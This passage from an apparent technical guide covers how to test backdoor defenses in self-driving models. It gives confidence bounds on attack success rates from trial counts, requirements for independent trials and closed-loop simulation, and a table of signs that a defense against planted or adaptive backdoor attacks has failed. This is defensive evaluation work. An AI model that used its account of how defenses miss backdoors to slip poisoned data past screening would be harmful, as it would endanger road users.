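*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) shows why the last step, closed-loop simulation, matters, although it studies a different kind of attack, in which one car sends false sensor data to another. When the researchers moved their attacks from recorded drives to a closed-loop simulator, the victim car braked needlessly on 9 of 12 roads and dangerously late in 4 of 10 cases. The simulator used to test a defended model should produce raw camera and LiDAR data, so that the test includes perception.

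### How many trials are enough

Suppose a planted backdoor never succeeds in n independent trials. If its true success rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

**upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n**

| Trials without a success | 95% upper bound on the ASR |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
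| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the attack fails in all 300 trials, the team can be fairly confident that the attack success rate (ASR) is below about 1%. One success raises that bound to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%. Even a 1% ASR may be too high if the trigger is beside a busy road.

The bound applies only to the trigger that the team tested. In the *BADControl* experiments, Acero found no crash in 30 runs on the LQR controller, which would suggest a crash rate below 9.5%. With the right maneuver, the crash rate was 78% to 100%. Acero was trying the wrong maneuvers, so more runs of the same search might not have helped.

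The trials must also be independent. Three hundred frames from ten approaches to the same cone are closer to ten trials than to 300, and if the attack fails in all ten trials, the upper bound on its success rate is still 26%. Each trial should be a separate drive, with its own place, light, speed and traffic.

The team measures the ASR in one model and releases another, trained on different data. The test therefore measures how reliably the pipeline removes a backdoor, which can vary from run to run, as it did with Anti-Backdoor Learning. If the defenses succeed in five training runs out of five, the 95% upper confidence bound on their failure rate is still 45%. Getting the bound below 5% would take 59 runs, all successful. Few teams can afford that with a full-size network, but they could do many runs on a smaller one and a few at full size.

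Small drops in normal driving performance are also hard to measure. Chen and colleagues used 100 trips per result, so at a failure rate of 20%, chance alone moves a result by about four percentage points either way. A team would need about 3,800 simulated trips per model to reliably detect a rise in failures from 2% to 3%.

### Signs of failure

The team should set its limits for passing the test before it sees any results, since no current law or standard sets them. Some failures are easy to mistake for success. In particular, the attack success rate (ASR) may be low because the backdoor never worked, even without the defense.

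| Sign | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The planted backdoor fails even without a defense | The test attack is too weak | Discard the result and plant a stronger one |
| The ASR is low, but the model still mishandles triggered scenes | The defense replaced the attacker's answer with another wrong one | Count it as a failure and change the defense |
| The defenses stop the ordinary attack but not the adaptive one | They all rely on an assumption the attacker can break | Add a defense that relies on a different assumption, then design a new adaptive attack |
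| Results vary widely between training runs | The defense is unstable | Replace it, or do enough runs to measure how often it fails |
| Driving gets worse with no planted attack, especially in rare scenes | The defense discards useful data | Review what it removed, restore rare scenes from trusted sources and retrain |
| The ASR rises after fine-tuning or compression | The last step reactivated the backdoor | Repair and retest the version that goes into the car |
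| The model passes on recorded data but crashes in simulation | Small errors add up, or the planner reacts badly to them | Hold the release, fix the planner or its fallback, and repeat the closed-loop test |
| Screening or inspection flags something in the release candidate that nobody planted | A natural weakness or a real attack | Stop the release, trace the samples to their source and retrain without them |

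The last sign is the most urgent because it concerns the model that will go into cars. Retraining without the suspect source also helps to identify the cause of the weakness. If the weakness disappears, the source probably caused it. If it remains, it may be a natural flaw, or the poison may have come from more than one supplier or from the base model.
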